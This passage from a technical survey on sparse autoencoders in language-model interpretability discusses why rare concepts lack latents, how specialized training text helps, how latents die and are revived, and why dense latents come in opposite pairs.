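To find out what decides whether a concept gets a latent, Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with an unambiguous one-word name and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the SAEs' training data. The counts contain some errors, since a search for "lead" also finds the verb. Common concepts nearly always had a latent and rare ones mostly did not. For each SAE, there was a frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having one, and this was slightly below

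1 / (number of latents that are not dead)

The largest SAE had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold frequency was slightly below one mention per 12 million tokens. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three SAEs roughly coincided.

Templeton and colleagues tentatively suggest that the pattern may come from Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item in a collection has a frequency proportional to 1/n. If an SAE with A live latents captured the A most common concepts, the rarest of them would have a frequency proportional to 1/A, which is the pattern they found. Capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would then take about a billion live latents. If an SAE must encounter each concept a certain number of times to learn it, the training text would also have to grow in proportion.

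The threshold for the largest SAE is too low for a sample of 10 million tokens to detect reliably. A latent that fired once per mention of a concept at that threshold would have about a 43 per cent chance of looking dead. Real latents often fire on several tokens per mention, which raises their density but also makes their firing come in bursts. Some of the latents the researchers counted as dead may therefore represent very rare concepts, but their data do not show how many.

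It is also unclear whether the SAE's training data or Claude's explain why a feature is missing. The SAEs learned from text much like Claude's training text, so a concept rare in one was rare in the other. Claude may never have formed a feature for a rare element, or it may have formed one that the SAE failed to learn.

### From neighbourhoods to coffee shops

Chris Olah, one of Templeton's co-authors, built a broader argument on these findings in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal notes. The SAE had found features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude can also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such places, so Olah infers that the model has at least a hundred times more features than the roughly 13 million already found, and that the remaining ones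 are correspondingly rarer. Claude can also identify Olah, but the SAE was far from having a latent for him. Olah adds that a model might have features for particular memorized passages, which would be extremely rare.

Olah concludes that most features may be too rare to find without a breakthrough, and calls them a kind of dark matter. In this analogy, SAEs are telescopes that at first showed only the brightest stars and now show fainter ones, but may leave much of the sky dark. Olah adds that each rare feature matters less because it is seldom active, and that a far more efficient training method could make these features possible to find.

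If Olah is right, there would be 1.3 billion live latents, a hundred times 13 million. Another note in the same collection describes a shortage of data even for a famous landmark. Anthropic researchers had Claude search 160,000 snippets of text, about 20 million tokens in all, for passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. They found too few to measure how reliably the bridge's latent fires when the text is about the bridge.

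The argument is weak where it infers that the model has a feature for this coffee shop because it knows about the shop. The model could instead identify the shop by a combination of more general features. Templeton and colleagues themselves note that a feature for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York state would together be enough to specify New York City. Thirty yes-or-no properties can distinguish more than a billion things. The knowledge may also be somewhere else in the model. Templeton and colleagues studied a single layer halfway through Claude, and the weights of later layers could turn a fairly general activation there into a specific answer.

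Combinations of latents seem to represent some concepts, but not completely. The Anthropic researchers who searched for latents representing the Golden Gate Bridge found signs that several latents together represent a broad topic, though they were unsure whether this fully explains why single latents often fail to fire on it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that latents can combine to detect a concept outside the training data, but may cover only part of its meaning. On Imagenette, a set of labelled photographs, a linear classifier trained on the original activations scored 0.998 out of 1, while the best combination of latents scored 0.897 with TopK and 0.752 with ReLU. The comparison favours the classifier, which had more help from the labels. Still, the activations contained information that the latents did not recover, even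 though the photographs show familiar objects.

A more direct test would be to collect the model's activations on one coffee shop's name across many sentences and subtract the general latents' contributions. If the shop has its own feature, a consistent direction should remain, and removing it should stop the model from producing facts about this shop but not about the one next door. If the model represents the shop as a combination of general features, little should remain after the subtraction.

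The London boroughs example suggested that the dictionaries are incomplete, and Olah's argument makes this very likely. But the number of facts a model knows is a poor guide to how many features it has, so the factor of a hundred is closer to a guess than an estimate.

### Changing the training text

A concept is rare only relative to some body of text. A physiologist can change the stimulus to find out what a quiet cell responds to, and a researcher can similarly train an SAE on text where the concept is common.

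Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, did this with the refusal direction, which is connected with a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests. This direction is the model's average activation at the end of harmful instructions minus its average at the end of harmless ones. The researchers trained two SAEs on the same layer of the small model Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one on 400 million tokens from the Pile, a large and varied text collection, and the other on 400 million tokens of chatbot conversations. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents, and all other settings were identical.

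Kissane and colleagues then checked how many latents each SAE needed to rebuild the refusal direction. One latent from the chat SAE rebuilt it better than 32 from the Pile SAE. The chat SAE's most relevant latents fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The Pile SAE's closest match seemed to be a broader latent for mentions of harm, which fired on words such as "bomb". They think harmful instructions are so rare in the Pile that the SAE, with its limited number of latents, did not learn one for them. This is consistent with the frequency threshold that Templeton and colleagues found.

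The experiment also helps to separate the effect of the model's training data from that of the SAE's. The model was the same in both cases and its activations contained the refusal direction, so the lack of a clear latent came from the SAE's training text. Kissane and colleagues also trained SAEs on the base model, the version of Qwen before chat training. A base-model SAE trained on conversations reconstructed the refusal direction better than a chat-model SAE trained on the Pile. These preliminary results come from one small model, with one SAE per combination of model and training text, and may not hold for larger models or newer SAE designs.

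Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, developed a general method for capturing rare concepts. They start with a small seed of relevant text, search a large corpus for similar passages, and continue training an existing SAE on those passages. For physics, they used a seed of 9,200 tokens to select 13.9 million tokens of web text. On physics papers, the resulting SAE's reconstructions damaged the model's predictions less than those of an SAE trained further on the full web corpus, with the same number of active latents in each. Selecting passages by similarity of meaning worked better than selecting them by shared keywords, especially on physics text in a different format.

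To see whether the gain came from rare concepts, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten tokens that each latent promotes most in the model's output. The specialized SAE's lists included many more of the rare tokens in physics papers. This is indirect evidence, since a latent can promote a token without firing on the concept behind it.

A second experiment tested whether the extra latents are useful. The researchers used a classifier that had learned to distinguish professors from nurses on data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses women, so it relied heavily on gender. They switched off the latents most responsible for this. Accuracy for the group classified least accurately, such as male nurses, rose from 24.4 per cent to 76.0 per cent with general SAEs and to 88.5 per cent with specialized ones. The specialized SAEs had 908 latents active on the task, compared with 602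 for the general SAEs, which had apparently missed some of the relevant latents. On this task, however, retraining the classifier nearly closed the gap, bringing the two versions to 89.0 and 89.5 per cent.

Muhamed and colleagues also changed the training objective. An SAE normally minimizes its average loss, which lets it neglect rare tokens. They replaced the average with

(1/t) · ln( (1/n) Σ e^(t·Lᵢ) )

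where Lᵢ is the loss on token i, n is the number of tokens and t is a setting called the tilt. With two tokens whose losses are 1 and 5, the ordinary average is 3. A tilt of 1 gives 4.3, and a very large tilt gives almost 5, the loss on the worse token. In a very small test model, this lowered the largest errors on rare tokens and raised the average error slightly. In the specialized SAEs, it further increased the share of rare tokens among those that the latents promote. But the latents also became broader and fired on more text. A rare concept may therefore be easier to detect in such an SAE without having a latent of its own.

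Other researchers train an SAE on one field from the start. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained about 15 to 20 per cent more variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs and had latents for concepts as specific as infectious mononucleosis. The frequency threshold may explain why, since a dictionary of 16,384 latents should capture concepts that occur at least once in about 16,000 tokens. A disease that comes up once in 10 million tokens of web text is far too rare, but it would be common enough in a medical corpus where it appears a thousand times as often. This is a rough extrapolation, because Templeton and colleagues measured the threshold on much larger SAEs. Part of the gain is probably also because exam questions vary less than web text and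 so are easier to reconstruct.

SAEs specialized for one kind of text work less well on other kinds. In the experiment by Kissane and colleagues, the chat SAE explained 81 per cent of the variance on conversations but 74 per cent on the Pile, and the Pile SAE showed roughly the reverse pattern. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares two SAEs trained on conversations, one for a small Llama model and one for a large one, as tools for labelling text. The larger model's latents were better labels than the smaller model's for text similar to the training data, but about equally good for other text. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) therefore uses a stricter test within medicine, requiring SAEs trained on one corpus to work on five others.

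All these methods also require researchers to know roughly what they are looking for. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that a poor seed can produce an SAE that misses the relevant concepts.

### Silent on one corpus, active on another

If some latents look dead only because the sample lacks the right text, they should start to fire on a different corpus. A latent's density can differ greatly between corpora. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) calculates each latent's density separately for each language and looks for latents that are dense in one language and specific to it. Suppose such a latent fired on 12 per cent of tokens in its language and never in any other, and this language made up a millionth of a mixed corpus. The latent's overall density would be about 1 in 8 million, and it would have a 30 per cent chance of looking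 dead in a sample of 10 million tokens.

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a study of automatically generated explanations, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison. They ran the same randomly chosen latents on samples from the Pile, the web corpus C4, Wikipedia and computer code. For the language model Apertus-8B, 264 latents were active on at least one corpus, but 20 of these were inactive on the Pile sample, even though the SAE had been trained on the Pile. For the smaller model Pythia-160M, all 258 active latents were active on the Pile sample.

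The 20 latents are not good evidence that a latent can be dead on one corpus and alive on another. Each sample had only 320,000 tokens, so a latent that stayed silent could still fire on up to about 1 in 100,000 tokens. The researchers also counted a latent as active only above a fairly high threshold, so some of the 20 may have fired weakly on the Pile. Chance alone could produce this result. C4 also activated exactly 244 of the 264 latents, and a second sample from the Pile would probably have activated some that the first missed. Without that second sample, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the change of corpus.

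*Enhancing Automated Interpretability* used text written specifically to activate dead latents, rather than a second corpus. The researchers took 1,850 latents of Gemma 2 2B that had not fired in Neuronpedia's sample. They guessed what each latent might represent from its effect on the model's output, and generated 1,600 candidate prompts. In the residual stream, 62 per cent of the latents fired on at least one prompt, but in the MLP layers, which process each token separately, only 9.1 per cent did. One latent that promoted words about games fired on a line about player agency and branching narratives.

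This proves that many "dead" latents can fire, but it is weaker evidence that they represent rare features. In 73 per cent of the successful cases, the prompt was just the marker that opens every text and one other token. Such a prompt is unlike a normal document, and models often behave unusually at the start of a text. Sentences written by a language model worked in only 70 cases. With 1,600 attempts per latent, some prompts may also have succeeded by chance.

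None of these studies shows a latent that is dead on a large sample of one corpus but fires regularly on another. To show this, researchers would need at least 10 million tokens from each corpus. They would also need a second sample of the same size from the first corpus, to measure how many latents that were silent in the first sample would fire in the second by chance.

A rare latent may stay silent even when the corpus contains the right concept. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) tested rare latents of a TopK SAE on paraphrases of texts that had activated them. The latents stayed active in 69 per cent of cases. In the other cases, stronger latents may have displaced them. The rare latents were also active on 45 per cent of paraphrases of unrelated texts, so whether they fired was only modest evidence of whether the original content was present.

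## Counts of dead and rarely firing latents

A latent can look dead because the sample contains too little of the right text, but training also produces dead latents. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs of the same design and size on language, vision, protein and genome models. The share of dead latents ranged from under 5 per cent to over 95 per cent. We need to know how latents die before we can use such a figure to draw conclusions about the model.

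### How a latent dies

Training lowers the loss in small steps, and at each step the gradient determines how much every weight changes. Suppose that a latent in a ReLU SAE is firing on a token. Its decoder direction d has length one, and its pre-activation is z. The slope of the loss with respect to z is

∂loss/∂z = λ − 2 (e · d)

where e is the reconstruction error and λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. The product e · d is large when the latent could remove more of the error by firing more strongly. If 2 (e · d) is greater than λ, the slope is negative and training raises z. If it is smaller, the penalty outweighs the benefit and training lowers z. With λ = 0.1 and e · d = 0.02, for example, the slope is 0.06, so the latent will fire a little more weakly on similar tokens in future.

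A latent whose direction is of little use becomes weaker each time it fires. It fires on fewer and fewer tokens, until no token in the training data brings it above its threshold. From then on, its encoder weights receive no gradient because the ReLU is flat below zero, and its decoder direction receives none because that gradient is proportional to the latent's value, which is now always zero.

TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but their latents can also die. Simon and colleagues point out that a latent with a positive pre-activation still gets no gradient if k other latents have higher pre-activations on every token.

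Bricken and colleagues report that more latents seemed to die with a high learning rate, small batches, too many training steps, or redundant data, meaning repeated passes over the same text or too many tokens from each passage. The choice of optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, also mattered. They present this as practical experience rather than the result of controlled experiments, but most of it makes sense. With a high learning rate, a single update can push a latent below its threshold on all text. Many tokens from one passage cause a burst of similar updates to a latent, which may have the same effect. To avoid this, they took only 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages and shuffled them.

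A low L0 also makes latents more likely to die, because fewer of them receive a gradient on each token. *Explanations that Transfer* reports this pattern for SAEs with 9,216 latents trained on Gemini text embeddings, which are vectors that summarize whole passages. The share of dead latents was 29.4 per cent with 64 active latents per passage, 14.1 per cent with 128 and 4.1 per cent with 256. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) found that dead latents took much longer to disappear in sparser SAEs, especially those with large dictionaries, and never fully disappeared in some of the sparsest.

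### Latents that are dead before training starts

A latent can also be dead before training starts. Simon and colleagues traced this to activations in which a few coordinates have a large, nearly constant value. In their example, one coordinate is about 1,000 on every token, while the others vary around zero by about 1. An encoder weight of +0.01 on the large coordinate adds 10 to the pre-activation, so the latent fires on every token, while a weight of −0.01 subtracts 10, so the latent never fires.

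More generally, if w is a latent's encoder direction, μ is the average activation and all biases start at zero, the pre-activation is

z = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

The term w · μ is the same for every token, and only w · (x − μ) depends on the text. Simon and colleagues measure the balance between the two with γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ contains the standard deviation of each coordinate. If the encoder directions are random and the varying part follows a bell curve, the share of latents that start with a negative pre-activation on every sampled token is

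P(dead) = Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 tokens. At γ = 1 this gives practically no dead latents. At γ = 2 it gives 1.7 per cent, at γ = 5 about 20 per cent and at γ = 15 about 39 per cent. The limit is 50 per cent, since about half of all random directions point away from the average. Competition makes matters worse in a TopK SAE. With 8,192 latents and k = 64, up to 99.2 per cent can start out dead, because the same 64 latents are strongest on every token.

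The formula assumes idealized activations, but γ also predicted well which real activations would produce more dead latents. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the initial share of dead latents was 0.82 for latents with negative pre-activations and 0.89 for those that lost the TopK competition.

These experiments also show that dead latents sometimes revive, although their weights receive no gradient. A latent that is dead because TopK selects stronger latents can start to fire when those latents shrink. In synthetic data with γ = 20, most such latents revived within about 200,000 steps. A latent whose pre-activations are negative on every input revives only if the shared bias that the SAE subtracts from each input gradually learns the average activation. When the researchers froze this bias, these latents stayed dead. With γ at 30 or more, 75 to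 90 per cent of all latents were still dead after two million steps.

Setting the bias to the average activation at the outset reduced the initial share of dead latents from 83 per cent to almost zero on the protein model ESM3, and from 98 per cent to under 5 per cent on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins. It did not work for the genome model Evo1, where 73 per cent of latents still started out dead. Only 4 of that model's 4,096 independent directions of variation account for 99 per cent of the variance, so latents that point in other directions rarely rank among the top k.

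Large constant offsets are less of a problem in language models. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried, so if a language model's SAE has many dead latents, the training settings are the more likely cause.

### A cluster of almost-dead latents

Some latents fire so rarely that they are effectively dead, but a count of dead latents leaves them out. Bricken and colleagues expected each latent to be either meaningful or completely dead, but many were in the lower of the two density peaks described earlier, with densities near 1 in 10 million. They concluded that this "ultralow density cluster" appears to be an artefact of training the SAE rather than a property of the language model.

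These rarely firing latents may be dying slowly. One piece of evidence is that longer training killed more of them. A latent's weights change only when it fires, so the process slows as the latent fires less often. With batches of 8,192 activations, a latent with a density of 1 in 10 million fires about once every 1,200 steps.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, repeated the experiment on another one-layer model and reached a different conclusion in a comment published with the original paper. Nanda found no dead latents, but more than half of the dictionary fired on fewer than 1 in 10,000 tokens. Almost all of these rare latents had nearly the same encoder direction, though their decoder directions differed. On one input, 95 per cent of them fired together. An SAE trained from a different random starting point arrived at the same encoder direction. This suggested to Nanda that the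 direction was "a true thing about the model", though Nanda could not work out what it meant.

A follow-up in Anthropic's February 2024 *Circuits Updates* offers an explanation that fits both sets of observations. These SAEs take the activations of MLP neurons as input, and some of those neurons are only weakly active on all text. The rare latents have almost all their encoder weight on these weak neurons. Ordinary latents have similar weight on them, but also have high weight on other neurons.

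The reason is the bias that the SAE subtracts from its input. Suppose a neuron's activation is always close to 0 and the corresponding entry of the bias is 0.2. The encoder then receives about −0.2 from that neuron on every token. A weight of 5 on this neuron therefore lowers a latent's pre-activation by about 1, as if the latent's own bias were 1 lower. Training can use these weak neurons to keep a useless latent from firing. Anthropic's researchers suggest that the rare latents never acquired a useful decoder direction, so each time they fired, training reduced their weights on the other neurons and left mostly the weights that suppress them.

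This would explain why the direction recurs across SAEs with different random starting points, since the weak neurons belong to the language model and stay the same. It may also explain why one input activated 95 per cent of the rare latents. If the normally weak neurons are strongly active on an unusual token, the weights that usually suppress these latents will switch nearly all of them on.

Nanda's attempt to remove the cluster also suggests that it is an artefact. When Nanda trained a new SAE that could not use the shared direction, a new cluster formed around a different one. We would expect this if useless latents have to be silenced during training and there is more than one way to do it. If the original direction had represented a feature, there would be no obvious reason for a replacement to appear.

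Nanda was therefore probably right that the direction reflects something real about the model, but it reflects which neurons are weakly active rather than a concept that half the dictionary represents. This explanation is partly a hypothesis, because nobody in these studies followed individual latents through training to check whether their weights on other neurons shrink. It covers SAEs that read MLP neurons and subtract a bias from the input, and rarely firing latents in other SAEs may have a different origin.

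Gao and colleagues found no separate cluster of rare latents. The logarithms of the latents' densities roughly followed a single bell curve, so a second peak isn't inevitable. However, their training method gives extra gradient to any latent that has not fired for 10 million tokens, which tends to move latents out of the region where the cluster would be.

### How researchers revive dead latents

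An SAE can be useful even if most of its latents are dead. Conmy and Nanda, in *Activation Steering with SAEs*, studied the language model GPT-2 XL using an SAE with 131,072 latents, most of them dead. They found a latent for anger, and adding its direction to the model's activations produced angry text more effectively than an existing method did. But dead latents use computation and leave fewer latents to reconstruct the activations, so researchers have developed several ways to revive or prevent them.

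Bricken and colleagues used resampling, which replaces a dead latent's weights. They did this at four points, after 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 training steps, in the following way:

1. Find the latents that have not fired in the last 12,500 steps. At 8,192 activations per step, this is about 100 million activations.
2. Measure the SAE's loss on 819,200 inputs and pick one input for each dead latent, with a probability proportional to the square of the loss. An input with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to be picked.
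3. Point the latent's encoder and decoder directions towards this input. Make the encoder weights small and set the latent's bias to zero, so that it fires only weakly at first.
4. Reset the optimizer's record of past gradients for these weights.

Resampling points the new latents towards inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly, so they have reconstruction error to reduce from the start. It increased the number of latents in the interpretable cluster and lowered the total loss. It also caused sudden jumps in the loss, and resampling too often made training break down.

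Ghost gradients, which Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton of Anthropic proposed in January 2024, change dead latents gradually. An extra calculation replaces each dead latent's ReLU with an exponential function, which is positive and has a nonzero slope even when the pre-activation is negative. An added loss then raises the pre-activation where the latent would be useful and turns its decoder direction towards the reconstruction error.

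In a companion note to the steering study, Senthooran Rajamanoharan of Google DeepMind found a flaw in the original version of ghost gradients. The fewer latents were dead, the larger the gradient each dead one received, so a single dead latent in a wide SAE could get an update orders of magnitude larger than if much of the dictionary were dead. Multiplying the ghost gradient loss by the share of dead latents corrected this. The corrected version performed about as well as resampling on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Anthropic had meanwhile found that ghost gradients helped a great deal on one-layer models but made little difference in initial tests on larger ones.

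Gao and colleagues use a simpler auxiliary loss, in which dead latents have to predict the reconstruction error:

e = x − x̂

ê = W_dec z_dead

total loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α ‖e − ê‖²

Here z_dead contains the pre-activations of the strongest dead latents, typically 512, and is zero for all others. The weight α is typically 1/32. The extra loss increases training compute by only about 10 per cent.

Suppose the SAE in the earlier worked example uses TopK with k = 2, so that latents A and D fire and the error is (1, 1). If the bias of dead latent C were 2.5 instead of −10, its pre-activation would be 0.5, too low to rank among the top two. The auxiliary loss would use C to predict the error as 0.5 · (0.71, 0.71), or about (0.36, 0.36), which would reduce the squared error of the prediction from 2 to about 0.8. A pre-activation of 1.41 would reduce it to zero, so the loss would train C to respond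 more strongly to this input.

With its actual bias, C has a pre-activation of −12. Gao and colleagues' code also applies a ReLU, so C contributes nothing and gets no gradient from the auxiliary loss either. In Simon and colleagues' experiments, the loss mostly kept weak latents from acquiring permanently negative pre-activations and did little for latents that had them from the start.

Gao and colleagues therefore combine the loss with an initialisation that makes each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction. A latent then fires on inputs that already contain the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe also uses initialisation to help prevent dead latents. It sets the biases so that each of M latents initially fires on a fraction 10,000/M of inputs, which is 1 per cent for a dictionary of a million. The recipe also includes a small penalty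 on latents that do not fire, which provides a gradient while they are silent. The researchers found this penalty extremely helpful.

### Dead shares from 2024 to 2026

The best-known figures, from 2024, are for Templeton and colleagues' three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. These had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, of which roughly 2, 35 and 65 per cent were dead. The number of live latents still grew, from about 1.0 million to 2.7 million and then 11.7 million, but much less than the total number of latents.

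Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the share of dead latents. A note published a month earlier on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread described the basic training method and reported that it left fewer than 1 per cent of latents dead without resampling or ghost gradients. A method that works well in one setting may work less well in a much larger dictionary.

Gao and colleagues found that, without remedies, up to 90 per cent of latents were dead in an SAE with 2 million latents for the small model GPT-2. With remedies, 7 per cent were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was for GPT-4. Because the model and the SAE size also differ, comparing the two figures doesn't show how much the remedies helped. In a separate test on GPT-2 alone, the auxiliary loss and the parallel starting directions accounted for most of the reduction in dead latents.

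Recent work has achieved low rates of dead latents, but not with every training method. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders, rather than SAEs, on Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. A transcoder predicts the output of an MLP layer from its input, and in the cross-layer version each latent can also contribute to the predictions for later layers. About 3 per cent of latents were dead with TopK and an auxiliary loss like Gao and colleagues', compared with 41.2 per cent with JumpReLU and a penalty on silent latents.

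| Source | Model | Latents | Training method | Dead share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million | ReLU | 2% |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 million | ReLU | 35% |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | ReLU | 65% |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 2 million | TopK, no remedies | up to 90% |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million | TopK, auxiliary loss, parallel start | 7% |
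| *Explanations that Transfer* | Gemini embeddings | 9,216 | k = 64, no auxiliary loss | 29.4% |
| *Explanations that Transfer* | Gemini embeddings | 9,216 | k = 64, auxiliary loss | 0.4% |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 32,768 per layer | JumpReLU, penalty on silent latents | 41.2% |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 32,768 per layer | TopK, auxiliary loss | 3.0–3.2% |

The two methods compared on Qwen3-8B used different losses against dead latents as well as different activation functions, so the result doesn't mean that JumpReLU is always worse. Zhuo and colleagues also report that many JumpReLU latents die if the number of active latents falls too quickly during training, which means the result depends on careful tuning.

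The share of dead latents measured on one layer may be a poor guide to the next. In ESM3, for example, Simon and colleagues found over 80 per cent dead latents in early layers and under 20 per cent in later ones with identical SAE settings. This matters to anyone using a ready-made collection such as *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which introduced JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It is safer to count the dead latents in the particular SAE one wants to use.

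### What a lower dead share shows

The share of dead latents can change greatly when researchers train a different SAE of the same size on the same activations, so it does not measure how many features a model has. In the SAE for Gemini embeddings, the auxiliary loss reduced the average number of dead latents over three runs from about 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216. The second average has a margin of error of 116, which is far smaller than the drop. On one layer of the protein model ESM3, about 75 per cent of latents were dead after ordinary training and about 25 per cent with the auxiliary loss. Almost none were dead when the SAE's bias started at the average activation.

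Templeton and colleagues' results also show that latents die even when the model has features left for them to represent. Their largest SAE had about 22 million dead latents, yet it lacked latents for many London boroughs that Claude can name.

The share of dead latents depends partly on the model. With identical settings, an SAE trained on GPT-2 has almost no dead latents and one trained on AlphaFold3 has 72 per cent, mainly because AlphaFold3's activations have a large constant offset. That offset is a property of the activations' shape and doesn't indicate how many concepts the model represents.

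Reviving latents also does not guarantee that they will represent anything. Simon and colleagues tested this on ESM3 by counting how many of 187 known biological concepts were accurately detected by at least one latent. The revived latents were useful when the bias was set to the average activation. An SAE with 2,048 latents then captured 100 concepts, compared with 73 for an ordinary SAE with 8,192. Rescaling each activation vector lowered the dead share from about 75 to about 20 per cent, but the SAE then captured fewer concepts than one with ordinary training.

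Nanda's replication had no dead latents, yet more than half of its dictionary seemed useless. Researchers who compare SAEs should report the whole distribution of densities and some test of what the latents represent, not only the share of dead latents.

### Whether a dead latent's direction means anything

A dead latent still has a decoder direction. If the latent has never fired, this direction usually does not show what the latent would represent if it fired, because the direction receives no gradient from the ordinary loss. In Gao and colleagues' design, the directions start out random, so without the auxiliary loss such a latent would keep its random starting direction.

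A dead latent that fired for a while before it died may have learned part of a useful direction. One that died again after resampling may still point roughly towards the activation that the researchers copied into it, so its direction would look more meaningful than a random one even if the latent had learned nothing in training.

According to Anthropic, the almost-dead latents in the ultralow cluster had decoder directions "indistinguishable from random" in Nanda's replication. These latents fired occasionally, so they had some chance to improve during training. It would be surprising if latents that had never fired had better directions.

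Many of the dead latents fired in the earlier experiment, which used prompts based on the words they promote, but this does not show that their decoder directions represent anything. A random direction also promotes some words more than others, so a list of promoted words is not in itself a sign of meaning. Whether a latent fires also depends on its encoder, which a prompt can activate even if the decoder direction represents nothing.

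A fair test would measure how much reconstruction error dead latents' decoder directions can remove, compared with random vectors, on text the SAE has not seen. The random vectors should vary in the same way as the model's activations, since almost any vector that resembles a typical activation will remove some of the error. The test should also treat latents that never fired, latents that died later and resampled latents separately. If some dead directions removed much more error than the random vectors, the SAE would have learned something useful that its encoder fails to detect, as with latent C in the worked example.

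## Experiments on latents that fire on many inputs

Unlike a rarely firing latent, which gives researchers too few examples, a dense latent gives them plenty, but they often can't see what the examples have in common. Dense latents are a small minority, roughly a hundred of 16,384 in the SAE for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B that Sun and colleagues studied in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. But each one fires on more than a tenth of all tokens, so together they make up at least ten of the latents active on an average token. Like the fast-firing neurons in the auditory cortex, they account for a far larger share of the activity than of the population.

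Researchers disagree about where dense latents come from. They may be by-products of training. The usual sparsity penalty depends only on the average density, so a few dense latents don't increase it if enough others fire rarely. Alternatively, dense latents may represent information that the model carries on every token. The position of a word in its sentence, for example, always matters for predicting what comes next, and an SAE could hardly represent it with latents that are mostly off. If dense latents are by-products, researchers should try to remove them, but if they represent real signals, an SAE without them gives a misleading picture of the model. Each explanation may be right for some latents.

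### Retraining without the dense directions

Sun and colleagues tested this by removing the part of the activations that dense latents reconstruct and training again. They worked at layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, in four steps:

1. Train a TopK SAE on a billion tokens of web text and find its dense latents.
2. Take the subspace that these latents span, meaning every vector that one can build by combining their directions, and delete that component from every activation.
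3. Train a new SAE on what is left.
4. As a control, repeat steps 2 and 3 with an equal number of latents that are not dense.

The SAE trained without the dense subspace had almost no dense latents, while the control SAE still had many. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training did not remove dense latents, and their number levelled off within about the first 100,000 steps.

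In the earlier worked example, deleting the direction of the always-on latent D turns the activation (3, 2) into (3, 0). A new SAE then has nothing to reconstruct along the second coordinate, so it doesn't need another latent like D. But if training tended to produce dense latents from any data, new ones should have appeared in other directions, as the almost-dead latents did in Nanda's replication. The experiment found the opposite, which is good evidence that dense latents depend on something specific in the activations.

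The control is imperfect because dense latents probably account for much more of the variance than an equal number of sparse ones, so the two deletions differ in the amount of variance removed as well as in the type of latent. A stricter control would delete directions that carry as much variance as the dense latents but that no dense latent uses.

Even with a perfect control, the test could not show that the model has a dense feature. Suppose that a thousand unrelated features are each present on 1 per cent of tokens, and that each feature's direction has a small positive or negative component along the same line. On average, ten features are present on a token, and the chance that none is present is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The activations would therefore vary along this line on almost every token. An SAE might assign dense latents to the line, and deleting it would make those latents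 disappear, even though every feature involved is sparse. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy sums of this kind.

The retraining experiment also provides little evidence about individual latents. If the model represents two quantities on every token, an SAE can represent them separately or use their sum and difference, with the same number of active latents either way. For two sparse quantities that rarely occur together, using the sum and difference would require two active latents where one would do, so the sparsity penalty favours separate latents. The penalty creates no such preference for dense quantities. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper, reports the expected result that SAEs with different random starting points arrived at the same dense subspace but divided it into different latents. The retraining experiment therefore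 establishes that the signal is in the activations, but interventions on the model are needed to determine whether it uses any particular dense latent's direction as a unit.

### Why dense latents come in opposite pairs

Most dense latents have a partner that points in almost exactly the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues measure this with an antipodality score. For latent i, it is

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of [ cos(encoderᵢ, encoderⱼ) · cos(decoderᵢ, decoderⱼ) ]

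where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. If two latents have an encoder similarity of −0.98 and a decoder similarity of −0.95, the product is 0.93. Two near-copies of the same latent would also score high, but the researchers checked and found no such duplicates. Most latents that fire on more than 30 per cent of tokens score above 0.9. Density and antipodality also rise together in GPT-2, in an earlier layer of Gemma, and in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

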